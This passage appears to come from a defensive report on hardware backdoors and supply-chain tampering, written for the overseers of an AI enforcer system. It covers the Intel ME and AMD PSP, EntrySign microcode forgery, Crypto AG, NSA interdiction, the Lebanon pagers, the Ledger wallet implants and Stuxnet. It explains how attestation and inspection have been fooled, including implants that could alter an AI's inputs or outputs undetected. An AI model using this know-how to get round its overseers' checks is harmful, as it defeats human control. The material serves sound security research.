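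In August 2017, Dmitry Sklyarov, Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy of Positive Technologies reported a better method. They found a setting with the comment "High Assurance Platform (HAP) enable" in the files of a program that Intel gives board makers for configuring the ME. HAP was a US National Security Agency programme for trusted computers. When the researchers changed this one bit, the ME stopped answering requests from the operating system. They traced the cause to firmware code that still lets the ME prepare the hardware and the main processor start, but then keeps the ME waiting in a loop instead of launching its remaining programs. The ME leaves the loop only when the computer's power controller sends it a message, for example after a request to restart or shut down. The researchers found no code that would let it leave this restricted mode.

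The Register's *Intel ME controller chip has secret kill switch* (2017) misleadingly calls the setting a kill switch in its headline, since the setting restricts the ME and leaves the computer working. Intel told the researchers that it had made the change for equipment manufacturers whose customer was evaluating the HAP programme. It added that it had done only limited testing and did not officially support the setting.

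The setting may not fully disable the ME. In the mailing-list message *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*, Pearson (2017), a developer at Raptor Engineering, objected that attackers could still exploit the code that remains. Positive Technologies had already conceded that the setting gives no protection against flaws in the firmware's earliest stages. The setting also changes a bit in Boot Guard, Intel's check on startup firmware, and the researchers couldn't work out what that bit does. It still seems a worthwhile precaution, because it keeps most of the ME's programs from running.

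### Flaws in the ME and one group that misused it

The ME's security record gives owners some reason to want it turned off. In 2017, researchers disclosed a flaw in AMT that scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Techdirt's *Recent Intel Chipsets Have A Built-In Hidden Computer* noted that the flaw had gone unnoticed for seven years, and that Google was trying to remove the ME from all its servers.

That November, Intel (2017) disclosed eight more flaws, some of which Ermolov and Goryachy had reported. They affected products from the first to the eighth generation of Core processors, as well as Xeon servers, which run a related version of the firmware. An attacker could run code that neither the user nor the operating system could see, and could also impersonate the ME, which would make some attestations unreliable. Seven of the flaws required local or physical access, which a repair technician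 would have. An attacker could exploit the eighth over a network, but only with existing administrator access.

Intel issued fixes, but planned none for ME versions 6 and 7 because it no longer supported them. This is a problem for anyone who wants to keep a machine running for decades. An AI enforcer's operators would have to replace some hardware because its manufacturer had stopped fixing the firmware, even if the chips still worked.

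The best-documented criminal or state use of the ME relied on an intended feature and exploited no flaw. In June 2017, Microsoft described a file-transfer tool used by PLATINUM, a well-resourced hacking group. According to Threatpost, the group mostly targeted governments, defence contractors, intelligence agencies and industries such as telecommunications. The tool sent data through an AMT feature that gives administrators a text connection to a computer. Firewalls and monitoring programs on the computer couldn't detect this traffic because it never passed through the operating system.

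Microsoft had found the tool on only a handful of computers in Southeast Asia, and knew of no earlier malware that used AMT in this way. The feature is off by default and needs a password, so the group must have had administrator privileges already. It may have stolen existing passwords or set up AMT itself. The case is good evidence that attackers will use a privileged subsystem to hide, but it isn't evidence either way about whether Intel meant them to. Microsoft's security product could still detect the misuse by looking for unusual behaviour.

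### The AMD Platform Security Processor

AMD's equivalent is an Arm core inside the main processor chip, with its own memory. The company introduced it in 2013 as the Platform Security Processor (PSP) and now calls it the AMD Secure Processor. It holds the keys for SEV, the feature that encrypts customers' virtual machines, and often acts as the computer's TPM, a component that stores secret keys and records which software the machine has started.

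*One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren and Krachenfels, 2021) describes how the PSP starts. The PSP first runs a short program from read-only memory. This program loads a public key from a flash chip on the board and compares the key's fingerprint with a stored value. If they match, the PSP uses the key to check the rest of its firmware, and only later starts the main processor. Owners therefore can't remove the PSP, though Pearson wrote that they can restrict it to some extent.

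Buhren and Krachenfels connected a $30 microcontroller to the lines that control the processor's voltage, and briefly lowered the voltage while the PSP was checking the key. Very occasionally this caused an error that made the PSP accept the attackers' key, and then any firmware signed with it. The attack worked on three generations of AMD server processors, Zen 1 to Zen 3.

On Zen 3, only 6 of 4,653 attempts succeeded, or about one in 775, even after the researchers had found the best timing. But the microcontroller restarted the machine automatically after each failure, so the average wait for a success was 46.5 minutes. Preparing the machine took less than four hours, and the device is small enough to leave inside a normal server case.

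The altered firmware could then decrypt a customer's virtual machine, while the machine's attestations remained valid. The researchers also extracted the secrets from which the PSP derives its attestation keys. With these, an attacker could forge attestations for any firmware version. AMD acknowledged the findings but gave the researchers no official statement. It can't rewrite the permanent startup program in chips it has already sold.

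In *faulTPM*, Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of fault to extract the secrets that a PSP stores when it acts as a TPM. After two to three hours with the computer, they could unlock a disk encrypted with Microsoft's BitLocker if the owner relied on the TPM alone. A PIN preserved some protection, depending on how hard it was to guess. The researchers considered stolen laptops, but a technician who unlocked an AI server's disk this way could presumably edit the stored software or weights and put the disk back.

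### EntrySign: altering the processor's own instructions

A more recent flaw let researchers change what AMD's main processors do when they execute an instruction. Processors carry out some instructions by running small internal programs called microcode. Manufacturers correct errors by issuing microcode updates, and the processor should accept an update only if the manufacturer has signed it.

Google engineers found that they could make AMD processors accept microcode updates that AMD had not signed, and named the flaw EntrySign. They reported it in September 2024, and Solar Designer (2025) relayed their public advisory in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* in February 2025. An attacker needed administrator privileges on the server itself, outside any virtual machine, but didn't have to open the case.

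The error was in how the processor calculated fingerprints of AMD's public key and of the update. It used CMAC, a method designed for two parties who share a secret key. CMAC divides the data into blocks and combines each block with the result so far. Leaving aside a final step, the calculation is

s_i = E_K(s_{i−1} ⊕ m_i),

where m_i is the current block, s_{i−1} is the previous result, and E_K is encryption with the key K. The symbol ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ.

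Anyone who knows K can alter an earlier block, calculate the new result s′_{i−1}, and then choose the next block to cancel the difference:

m′_i = m_i ⊕ s_{i−1} ⊕ s′_{i−1}.

Suppose the original result is 0110 and the next block is 1010. Combining them gives 1100. If the altered data changes the result to 0011, the attacker replaces the next block with 1111, which again gives 1100. Everything after that is the same, including the final fingerprint. A proper cryptographic hash has no secret key and doesn't let an attacker calculate a replacement block this way.

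Every processor needs the key K to check updates, so extracting it from one chip would compromise all the chips that share it. In March 2025, Solar Designer passed on Google's account that the engineers had obtained the key from an old Zen 1 processor and found that it was an example key printed in a NIST publication about CMAC. According to that account, AMD had used the key until at least Zen 4.

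As a demonstration, the engineers released an update that made RDRAND, the instruction that supplies random numbers, always return 4. They also made it mark the number as invalid, so that correctly written programs would reject it. A hostile update could presumably omit this safeguard. It would then make random numbers predictable, as the doping trojan designed by Becker and colleagues did, but the attacker wouldn't need a foundry.

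For an AI enforcer, EntrySign is closer to the main concern than a flaw that only exposes secrets. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-36347* reports AMD's view that malicious microcode undermines the integrity of the processor's instructions. An attacker could in principle make one instruction give a wrong result in chosen circumstances. However, most of an AI model's arithmetic runs on accelerators rather than these processors. Microcode updates also disappear when the power goes off, so an attacker would have to reload theirs each time or hide it in the startup firmware. The Google team showed that it could control an instruction, but did not show that it could control a model's answers.

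In December 2024, AMD gave computer makers a fix that replaces CMAC with a secure hash. AMD added its newest server processors, Zen 5, to the list of affected products in April 2025. *EntrySign* (2026), a notice from the makers of Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, explains that an operating-system update can't fully fix the flaw. The owner also needs new startup firmware from the computer's manufacturer. Without it, the processor can't accept updates in the new format, so it misses later corrections as well.

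Unpatched machines have been useful to researchers. In *The Angry Path to Zen*, a talk at a hacker conference in December 2025, Kollenda presented tools for writing and testing custom microcode on Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors. The tools make independent study of AMD's microcode easier, but they also reduce the skill needed to attack a machine whose owner never installed the fix.

### The dispute over vendor control

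Critics object to these subsystems even when they contain no known flaws. The ME runs only code that Intel has signed, so owners who distrust that code can't replace it. EFF, a US digital-rights group, argued in 2017 that undiscovered flaws were inevitable and that owners had no reliable record of what the ME was doing. EFF wanted Intel to let customers audit the code and switch the ME off, or at least install a minimal version that outsiders could inspect. Tom's Hardware's *Intel AMT Vulnerability Shows Intel’s Management Engine Can Be Dangerous* reported similar calls for AMD to publish the PSP's firmware.

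TechRepublic's *Is the Intel Management Engine a backdoor* calls the ME a backdoor because it fits a common definition of the term, a way around normal authentication. The article also quotes Steve Grobman, an Intel technology chief, who wrote that "Intel does not put back doors in its products". He also said that Intel's products don't give the company access to a computer without the user's explicit permission.

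The evidence favors Intel in this argument. The ME's existence is public, AMT requires a password, and nobody has shown that Intel or AMD deliberately used either subsystem against a customer. But the critics are right that owners have to take much of this on trust. The ME would accept malicious firmware as genuine if Intel signed it, whether willingly or under government pressure, or if somebody else signed it with a stolen key.

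Signing also protects owners. Without it, a technician could replace the PSP's firmware and would not need to glitch the voltage. An ideal design would let the owner choose whose signature the chip accepts. A regime with its own chip designers might insist on this, but it would then have to guard its signing key for as long as the AI enforcer ran.

### Similar processors in AI accelerators

The GPUs in AI data centres also have privileged controllers. Since 2018, NVIDIA's GPUs have contained a GPU System Processor, which takes over setup and management tasks from the driver on the main computer. NVIDIA published the source code of its Linux kernel driver in 2022, but the driver still loads closed firmware signed by NVIDIA. AMD's GPUs contain a version of the PSP that checks and loads firmware for other parts of the chip.

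These controllers may matter more to an AI enforcer than the ME does, because they are on the same chip that processes the model's weights, but there is much less public research on them. Chinese officials have suggested that NVIDIA's chips may contain backdoors, which NVIDIA denies. A privileged controller is not evidence of a backdoor, because a chip this complex needs something to start and manage it. But the owner can't inspect the firmware's source code to confirm that the controller does nothing else.

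### Four functions that outsiders found

The ME and the PSP are documented in outline, but researchers have found functions in other chips that the manufacturers hadn't told customers about.

In 2012, Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs reported a backdoor in the ProASIC3, a reconfigurable chip with military and civilian customers. They found undocumented commands on its test port and measured the chip's power consumption to recover the secret key that unlocked them. The commands let them read and change the chip's configuration, which the manufacturer had said nobody could read back. Microsemi, the American owner of the design, replied that the chip had an internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis, but no designed way around customers' security. Some early news reports blamed China, but the researchers had no evidence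 of this. A test facility is the most likely explanation, but it was still a serious problem for customers who had relied on the chip to keep their designs secret.

The Fudan case is harder to explain innocently. In August 2024, Philippe Teuwen of the French security company Quarkslab described the FM11RF08S, a contactless card chip made by Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics. Hotels and offices use such cards to open doors. The chip accepted an undocumented login with a key that was the same on every card of that model. Someone who knew this key and had access to a card for a few minutes could recover all its other keys and copy the card.

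Teuwen called this a hardware backdoor, which fits because the function gives hidden access whatever its purpose. A universal key in a security product is also hard to explain as a simple mistake. But he found another such key in an earlier Fudan chip, and that key also opened some old cards from the European manufacturers NXP and Infineon. This makes it less likely that Fudan alone planned the function, which may have come from an older design or a shared testing method. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is correct.

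In December 2023, Kaspersky, a Russian security company, described a hardware function that attackers had already used in a spying campaign that infected iPhones belonging to its own staff. In the campaign, which Kaspersky named Operation Triangulation, the attackers wrote data to hardware registers that Apple's software didn't use, to get around a protection on the innermost part of the operating system. They also had to supply a code that at first looked like a secret password but was calculated from the data.

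Hector Martin, a developer who had studied Apple's chips in detail, later worked out that it was an error-correcting code of the kind that memory uses. This suggested that the registers gave engineers direct access to the chip's cache for testing. Kaspersky thought the function was probably meant for debugging or testing, or had been left in by mistake, and didn't know how the attackers had learned of it. Russia's security service had accused Apple of helping US intelligence, which Apple denied. The attack was deliberate, but that doesn't show that the hardware was designed for it.

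The weakest claim concerned the ESP32, a cheap wireless chip from the Chinese company Espressif, which has sold more than a billion of them. In March 2025, the Spanish company Tarlogic announced that it had found a backdoor in the chip, consisting of 29 undocumented Bluetooth commands that could, among other things, read and change its memory. But normally only software that already controlled the chip could send these commands, and such software could do a lot of harm without them. Tarlogic soon started calling them a "hidden feature" instead. Espressif said they were for debugging, that nobody could trigger them by Bluetooth alone, and that it would offer an update to remove access to them. Calling the commands a backdoor was a mistake, but Espressif would have avoided the confusion by documenting them from the start.

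### Why the silicon rarely settles intent

Engineers need ways to look inside a failed chip, and an intruder wants much the same access. A manufacturer may well protect a test function with a secret key to keep customers and thieves from using it. A competent spy would try to make a backdoor look like a test function or a careless mistake.

Finding a suspicious feature should therefore change an observer's mind only as far as the feature is more common in backdoors than in innocent functions. In terms of odds,

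odds after the finding = odds before × P(feature | backdoor)/P(feature | innocent).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 100 undocumented functions is a deliberate backdoor, and that 80% of backdoors and 20% of innocent functions have a universal secret key. Finding such a key raises the odds that a function is a backdoor from 1:99 to 4:99, which is still only about a 4% chance. Someone who was already more suspicious of the manufacturer would reach a higher figure from the same chip, which helps explain why the arguments last so long.

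EntrySign looks like an error, because someone building a backdoor would have little reason to use a key that anyone could look up in a NIST document. Still, a saboteur could have chosen that key so that the flaw would pass as a mistake.

Evidence from outside the chip is usually more helpful for establishing a function's purpose. The HAP setting is the clearest case in this section because a comment in Intel's files named the programme, and Intel then confirmed the connection. From the bit alone, researchers would have learned only that the ME could stop early. Design records, emails and testimony can show why engineers added a function and who knew about it. If a manufacturer put a function only in one customer's chips, that would also suggest it was not a test circuit, since a test circuit would normally be in all of them.

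The overseers of an AI enforcer would have to close off a dangerous function whether it was planted or left in by mistake, because a technician who learned of a forgotten test command could use it as effectively as a deliberate backdoor. Intent matters more when they choose their next supplier, because a company that planted a backdoor could hide the next one better, while one that made a mistake may be safe to buy from again once it has fixed the flaw.

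## Confirmed interception and implants in delivered equipment

Researchers can argue for years about why a chip contains a hidden function, but in a handful of cases the purpose of an alteration is clear because somebody recovered the altered device, leaked the files of the people who altered it, or admitted responsibility. Most of these were spying, but one was a theft and another killed dozens of people.

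### Bugs in American typewriters in Moscow

From about 1976 to 1984, Soviet intelligence used bugs hidden in 16 electric typewriters to collect what American diplomats typed in Moscow and Leningrad. The bugs are physical proof. Engineers at the US National Security Agency (NSA) took them apart, and the agency's museum has exhibited the metal bar that hid one. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012) describes the agency's search for the bugs, called Project GUNMAN.

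The typewriters were IBM Selectrics, which print with a ball that turns to bring the right character over the paper. Metal arms control the ball, and typing each character moves a different combination of them. The Soviets replaced six arms with nonmagnetic ones that had a strong magnet in the tip, and hid magnetic sensors in a hollow bar that ran along the machine. The sensors detected which arms moved, and the electronics reduced each movement to four bits, stored up to eight characters, and sent them by radio in a short burst to a nearby listening post.

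Four bits have only 16 possible values, so some of the 26 letters must have shared a value. NSA analysts used probability to work out how the Soviets had likely recovered the text. The bug also missed spaces and hyphens, because the ball didn't move for them.

American inspectors had several chances to find the bugs. Their radio equipment dated partly from the 1950s and couldn't register the bugs' short bursts. The Soviets also hid the bursts in the same frequency band as their television stations, and could switch the bugs off remotely when inspectors were around. In 1978, a technician examined the typewriters but X-rayed only the motor and the power components. He assumed that a bug would draw its power there, but the bugs in Moscow at that time ran mostly on batteries.

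The successful search began with a warning from another country, which had found a different Soviet bug in its own embassy's equipment. Crypto Museum identifies the country as France and the equipment as a teleprinter in Moscow. In February 1984, President Reagan approved a plan to replace the American embassy's electronic equipment and examine the old machines at NSA headquarters. About 25 people compared X-rays of each item with X-rays of known clean ones. On 23 July, a technician noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch, X-rayed the rest of the machine, and found circuits inside the bar, which looked like a single piece of metal to the naked eye. The technician said he had been lucky and could easily have missed it.

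Maneki reports that the Soviets most likely fitted the bugs while their customs officials held the typewriters. A skilled technician could have done it in half an hour, and there was no sign that any American had helped. Nobody could establish which secrets had leaked. The State Department destroyed its inventory records every two years, so investigators couldn't tell who had used the machines. The operators of an AI enforcer would face the same difficulty unless they kept records of every replacement part for as long as the system ran.

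### Crypto AG, a supplier that spies owned

Unlike the supplier in the typewriter case, the Swiss company Crypto AG was dishonest. It sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. From 1970, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly owned the company and sold many of its customers machines whose encryption the agencies could break.

The proof comes from the agencies' internal histories. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) draws on a 96-page CIA history, a German oral history and interviews. American and German officials didn't dispute that the documents were authentic. The Délégation des Commissions de gestion, the Swiss parliamentary body that oversees the intelligence services, also had no doubt that the American history was authentic, although it noted some errors about Switzerland (*Affaire Crypto AG*, 2020).

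American influence on the company began long before the purchase. The National Security Archive, an American research group, describes a "handshake deal" between the company's founder, Boris Hagelin, and the American codebreaker William Friedman. Crypto Museum calls the early arrangement a "denial operation", meaning that it kept strong machines from certain buyers. The agencies later began to weaken the machines.

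One way to do this is to tamper with the stream of seemingly random symbols that a machine combines with the message. If m is the message, k the stream and ⊕ the bit-by-bit comparison used in EntrySign, the machine sends c = m ⊕ k. The stream should never repeat. If it does, and the machine uses the same k for two messages, an eavesdropper can combine the two transmissions:

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂.

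Combining two messages encrypted with the same secret stream cancels out the stream, and codebreakers can often separate the messages by guessing common words. A customer who tested the machine would see it encrypt and decrypt correctly, and would have to study the stream closely to notice the repetition.

According to Miller, Crypto's machines at times accounted for about 40% of the foreign government messages the NSA decoded. The Soviet Union and China never bought them because they suspected the company's ties to the West. Other governments kept buying despite several warnings. In 1992, Iran arrested a Crypto salesman, who didn't know he was selling rigged equipment. The BND left the partnership in the early 1990s for fear of exposure, but the CIA carried on until 2018.

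People inside the company had also noticed the weaknesses. According to The News International's *The intelligence coup of the century-6*, a reprint of part of Miller's article, the engineer Peter Frutiger travelled to Damascus several times to deal with complaints about Syria's machines, and apparently fixed their weaknesses without permission. The NSA found that it could no longer read Syria's diplomatic messages, and Crypto's chief executive fired Frutiger in 1977. That year the company's head of research and development, apparently Frutiger, told the Swiss police that Crypto was deliberately building flaws into machines for export. A police inquiry in 1994 and 1995 did not establish who owned the company.

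The Délégation des Commissions de gestion found that Swiss military intelligence had known about the weakened machines since the autumn of 1993. It had collected technical details and customer lists so that it too could decode the machines' messages, and it didn't tell the police or its own minister. A deliberate weakness can therefore benefit people its designers didn't intend to help. The delegation advised the Swiss government to buy encryption only from suppliers that develop and build it in Switzerland, where officials can inspect the equipment and influence its design.

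This case is the most relevant of the confirmed cases to an AI enforcer that runs for decades. A corrupt supplier kept its customers' trust as its technology changed from mechanical gears to software, even though dozens of governments had reason to look for flaws. But the Syrian episode shows that one honest engineer could undo the sabotage during a repair. The agencies also used the machines only to read customers' messages, not to alter them.

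### NSA interception of deliveries

The NSA has altered equipment on its way to buyers, a practice called interdiction. The main evidence is internal documents that journalists published in 2013 and 2014, because nobody is publicly known to have recovered and examined a machine altered this way.

The journalist Glenn Greenwald published the clearest account of interception in his book *No Place to Hide*. In an internal article from June 2010, an NSA manager explained that staff diverted servers and routers bound for surveillance targets to a secret location, installed implants, repacked the equipment and sent it on. Photographs show people opening a Cisco carton and working on the equipment. In one case, an implant first contacted the agency several months after delivery, and the agency then used it to explore the target's network. Unlike a counterfeit, an intercepted router is a genuine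 product with a valid serial number. Cisco protested to President Obama and later said it would ship some sensitive customers' orders to decoy addresses.

In December 2013, the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published about 50 pages, most dated 2008 or 2009, from an NSA catalogue of implants. One product, COTTONMOUTH-I, hid a radio in a USB plug and cost $1,015,000 for 50 units, or $20,300 each. The catalogue also listed DEITYBOUNCE, which altered the startup firmware of Dell servers, and JETPLOW, which did the same to Cisco firewalls.

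GODSURGE worked through a debugging connection to the main processors of two Dell server models. To install it, technicians had to take out the server's main board and add components that Dell had left off.

The catalogue proves that the agency had these tools, but not how often it used them. The server models are long obsolete, and newer servers check their firmware more strictly. Interception during delivery is much less outdated, since new servers are still shipped to customers. The products whose purpose is public mostly gave the agency access to a computer or network, and an operator would have needed to do more work to change a particular program's results.

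### The exploding pagers in Lebanon

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to Hezbollah, a Lebanese political party and armed group, exploded at almost the same moment. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. Lebanon's health minister put the toll for both days at 37 dead and nearly 3,000 wounded, and the dead included two children. In November, a spokesman for Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu confirmed that Netanyahu had approved the pager operation. Reuters journalists also saw photographs of a dismantled battery pack, which are further evidence that the devices had been altered.

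The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese manufacturer. Gold Apollo said it hadn't made them and had only licensed its name to BAC Consulting, a company in Budapest. The Hungarian government described BAC as an intermediary with no factory in the country. *The New York Times*, citing intelligence officers, reported that BAC was an Israeli front and that at least two more shell companies hid the people behind it. Former Israeli agents later told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that they had made the pager larger to fit the explosive, and that the walkie-talkie operation had begun about ten years earlier.

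A Reuters investigation published in October 2024 reported that Hezbollah put the pagers through airport security scanners when they arrived in February 2024, and no alarm went off. Each battery pack contained about six grams of plastic explosive in a thin sheet between two cells, with a strip of flammable material in place of the usual metal detonator. The attackers had also created web pages and online discussions about the product, which would have reassured a buyer who looked it up. Hezbollah noticed that the batteries ran down faster than expected, but it was still handing out pagers hours before the attack.

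Comparing two pagers from the same order would presumably have revealed nothing, because the attackers had built the explosive into the product. Comparing the battery's weight with the energy it stored might have raised suspicion. The case shows that a state can control a product's manufacture well enough to hide a destructive payload in thousands of units. It is much weaker evidence that a state could subtly change a computer's results, since the attackers didn't need to understand what the pager's circuits were doing to build the payload.

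### Implants in Ledger wallets

The most recent case involves criminals and a hardware wallet, a device built to store and protect the keys that control its owner's cryptocurrency. During setup, the wallet displays a 24-word recovery phrase, from which any compatible device can rebuild the keys. There are 2^256 possible phrases, so guessing one is hopeless, but anyone who sees the words can take the money.

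Ledger, a French company, protects the keys with a security chip. Its software offers a "Genuine Check", in which the chip proves it is authentic, much as an AI accelerator attests its identity.

On 9 October 2026, thieves emptied hundreds of cryptocurrency accounts. Zetter (2026), in *Who Is Planting Backdoors in Ledger Crypto Wallets?*, cites the research company Bitquery's count of about 315 accounts linked to wallets from CryptoBilis, an authorised Ledger reseller for Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines. Ledger examined an affected wallet and found an implant. According to The Block (2026), Ledger's security team confirmed on 13 October that the implant captures the recovery phrase during setup and sends it over the mobile phone network. It doesn't modify the security chip or Ledger's operating system, or alter transactions.

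Mark Karpelès, the former head of the cryptocurrency exchange Mt. Gox, said he had bought a tampered wallet in Malaysia, and published photographs of it. Help Net Security's *Hidden implant in Ledger hardware wallets linked to $93M theft* (2026) describes a small circuit board under the screen, where there would normally be padding. The board carried a microcontroller, an antenna, a mobile data chip and an electronic SIM card, and recorded the words as the screen displayed them. The wallet had arrived in intact shrink wrap and passed the Genuine Check.

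The check correctly identified the chip that runs Ledger's firmware as genuine. Tom's Hardware's *Ledger to review sales and anti-tamper policies* (2026) explains that the implant was entirely outside that chip, so the check could not detect it.

The thieves could collect recovery phrases quietly and use them all at once. Bitquery told customers that more than 80% of the drained wallets it had traced first received funds in June or later, which suggests that the thieves may have had some phrases for months. Ledger's first advice covered only purchases from the previous 90 days.

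Outside estimates of the losses are more than $86 million (The Block), more than $93 million (Help Net Security) and about $102 million (Zetter). These figures come from researchers who traced payments on public ledgers. Ledger said in October that it had not fully verified them or the number of victims.

Zetter reports that the hardware researcher Joe Grand had already found implants in several Ledger wallets from unauthorised online sellers and told the company in March 2026. Ledger had for years advised customers to avoid such sellers. The attackers then got their devices into authorised shops, where that advice made customers less suspicious. They also seem to have improved their production. According to Tom's Hardware's *Store-bought hardware crypto wallets had secret chips installed*, Karpelès thought the earlier implants were handmade but the later ones looked manufactured to order.

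### The spread to Berlin and Dubai

In August, a German customer who calls himself Johannes bought a wallet from MediaMarkt, a large European electronics chain. He opened it in October and reported finding an implant, then bought another from a different branch and reported an implant in that one too. MediaMarkt had stopped selling Ledger devices by 13 October. Karpelès also reported an implant in a wallet from Singapore's airport, but Ledger did not confirm a link to the CryptoBilis case.

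Ledger suggested that resellers might have bought stock from illegitimate sources or resold returned wallets that someone had tampered with. Johannes doubted this because a MediaMarkt employee had told him that his wallets were new and that the chain sent returned ones back to Ledger, but one employee's word is weak evidence about a whole distribution network. Stock records apparently link at least one of his wallets to Aqipa, a distributor that supplies shops across Europe, but this doesn't show that Aqipa or its staff altered anything.

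By 18 November, Ledger had confirmed tampered wallets in Berlin and was investigating two suspected ones in Dubai. Coin Insider's *Ledger Warns Berlin Buyers as Wallet Tampering Probe Expands* (2026) reports that the company asked anyone who had bought a Ledger in Berlin since January to contact it. The company had also found an affected Nano Gen 5, a model not previously listed as affected. All the confirmed wallets had the same type of modification, and none had come directly from Ledger's online shop. Ledger did not say how many devices had been altered. The published findings don't establish who fitted the implants or exactly where.

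Ledger now offers to X-ray suspect wallets at its factory in Vierzon, France. An implant that can evade an electronic check may still be obvious on an X-ray, as the typewriter bugs were.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Stage of access | Time undetected | Means of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow typewriters | Transit, probably at Soviet customs | Nearly 8 years | A foreign warning, then X-rays |
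| Crypto AG | Design, directed by the owners | 50 years until full exposure, despite earlier suspicions | Leaked agency histories |
| NSA interdiction | Transit | Unknown | Leaked NSA documents |
| Lebanon pagers | Manufacture | About 7 months after delivery | The explosions |
| Ledger wallets | Distribution, exact point unknown | Unknown, probably months for some | Thefts, then people opening wallets |

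The buyers' routine checks failed in every case where they were recorded. The GUNMAN search worked because the NSA had been warned, had clean machines for comparison, and could examine the equipment at home without Soviet interference. An AI data centre could copy much of this approach by keeping X-rays of known good boards and comparing each spare part with them on arrival. That should expose an extra component, but not a few swapped cells inside a chip.

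The table omits undiscovered operations, so its times are a poor guide to how long such tampering usually lasts. Leaked documents exposed two of the five operations, and the attackers revealed two others by using what they had planted.

Most of the attackers worked outside the protected chip. The Soviets captured text from the typewriters before anyone could encrypt it, the thieves read Ledger's phrases from the screen, and the pagers' explosive was in the battery. Crypto AG is the clear exception, because its owners weakened the encryption itself. Working outside the chip is much easier because it requires neither a chip factory nor knowledge of the chip's design.

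An AI enforcer could be vulnerable in the same way. Someone might leave its accelerators untouched and add an implant that changes questions before they reach the chips or decisions after they leave, and every chip would still pass attestation. None of the confirmed cases involved altering messages this way, and rewriting messages convincingly is harder than copying them. Signing each message would stop most of these changes, but only if the protected chip does the signing internally and the overseers check the signature on a device that nobody has altered.

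## Stuxnet and other sabotage carried in by contractors

Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, made machines at an Iranian uranium plant run wrongly while their operators saw normal readings. None of the implants described earlier is known to have done this. Stuxnet was entirely software, and engineers who serviced the plant probably carried it in without knowing.

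### How outsiders reach an isolated site

Operators of secret or dangerous plants often keep their control systems off the internet, an arrangement known as an air gap. This stops attackers from breaking in over the internet, but the plants still need outsiders to install equipment, repair faults and update programs.

Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs) run the equipment. They read sensors, open and close valves, and set the speed of motors. A PLC has no screen or keyboard, so engineers write its program on an ordinary Windows computer, often a laptop, then connect it to the PLC. They keep the program and its settings in a project file, which may travel between the contractor's office and the plant on a USB stick.

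In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), Langner, a German consultant on industrial control systems, argues that contractors are the easiest way into a well-guarded site. He points out that many are very good at a narrow engineering job but poor at computer security. Guards let them in because the plant has asked them to come. Spare parts are another way in. Langner reports that before Stuxnet, saboteurs had supplied Iran's nuclear programme with manipulated mechanical and electrical equipment.

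### The five companies infected first

The oldest known version of Stuxnet was in circulation by November 2007. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues report in *Stuxnet 0.5* that it spread only through project files for Step 7, the Siemens software used to program PLCs. Opening an infected project started Stuxnet. Versions from 2009 onwards could spread through USB sticks and local networks to computers that didn't have Step 7. Langner suspects that the attackers had lost their direct route to the people who worked on the plant's systems.

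Each copy of Stuxnet's later versions recorded the computers it had passed through. The *Stuxnet Dossier*, a 2011 report by the American security company Symantec, used 3,280 copies to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten. These ten occurred between June 2009 and May 2010 at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. In one case, the first infection came only 12 hours after the attackers finished that version, which suggests that they delivered it more or less directly. Langner (2011) had no access to the data but found this history plausible.

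Symantec did not name the organisations. SC Magazine's *First Stuxnet victims identified* reported that researchers at Kaspersky had identified them in 2014 as Foolad Technic, Behpajooh, Neda Industrial Group, Control-Gostar Jahed and Kala Electric. All five worked in industrial control in Iran, according to Kaspersky's *Stuxnet Patient Zero*.

Behpajooh, an automation company in Isfahan, was infected three times. The version that reached it in March 2010 accounts for 69% of the infections Symantec traced. Kaspersky's research site Securelist notes that the first infected computer's network address changed six days later, which may mean it was a laptop that only sometimes connected to the office network. At another company, which Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* identifies as Kala Electric, one USB stick infected three computers on the same day, two of them 17 seconds apart by their own clocks.

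The published records don't show which laptop or USB stick carried Stuxnet into the enrichment plant at Natanz. Symantec described entry through a contractor as speculation, whereas Langner treats it as established. For the later versions, a contractor is by far the most likely route, because the attackers would have had little reason to pick five Iranian companies in the same line of work unless those companies could lead them to the plant.

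Contractors probably also spread Stuxnet to the rest of the world by carrying it to their other customers, whose own contractors carried it further. By late September 2010 it had infected about 100,000 computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran. Langner explains that it could not have escaped, as a popular story says, when an engineer connected a laptop to an infected controller at Natanz, because the controllers held only the sabotage code and not the part that spread.

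### How the attackers changed the controllers

On an engineer's computer, Stuxnet replaced the file that Step 7 uses to communicate with a PLC. The replacement passed on 93 of the original file's 109 functions unchanged and intercepted the other 16, including those for reading and writing programs. When the engineer connected to a PLC of the right type, Stuxnet added its own code to the PLC's program. If the engineer then read the program back to check it, Stuxnet removed the added code from the copy on the screen.

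The engineer was therefore checking the controller with a tool that the attackers had altered. Someone with a clean laptop could have seen the extra code, and Langner says searching an engineering computer for a single file name would have revealed the infection. A data centre has the same weakness if technicians use one laptop both to install firmware and to confirm it is genuine.

None of this required a hardware trojan. The controllers were standard Siemens products, and Langner found that the attackers took control of them using the controllers' normal features. Altering the chips would have been much harder. Siemens introduced the larger of the two controller models around 1999, before Iran had equipped Natanz, so anyone who hid a trojan in its original chips would have had to guess how the plant would work. With software, the attackers could wait until they knew how the plant worked,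 and could send a new version when they wanted to try something else.

### Raising the pressure and changing the speed

A uranium enrichment centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast in a tall cylinder, called a rotor, to separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. Iran connected its centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades, each with 15 stages. The centrifuges broke often, so the plant had a protection system that could close valves around a failing machine and release excess gas if the pressure rose.

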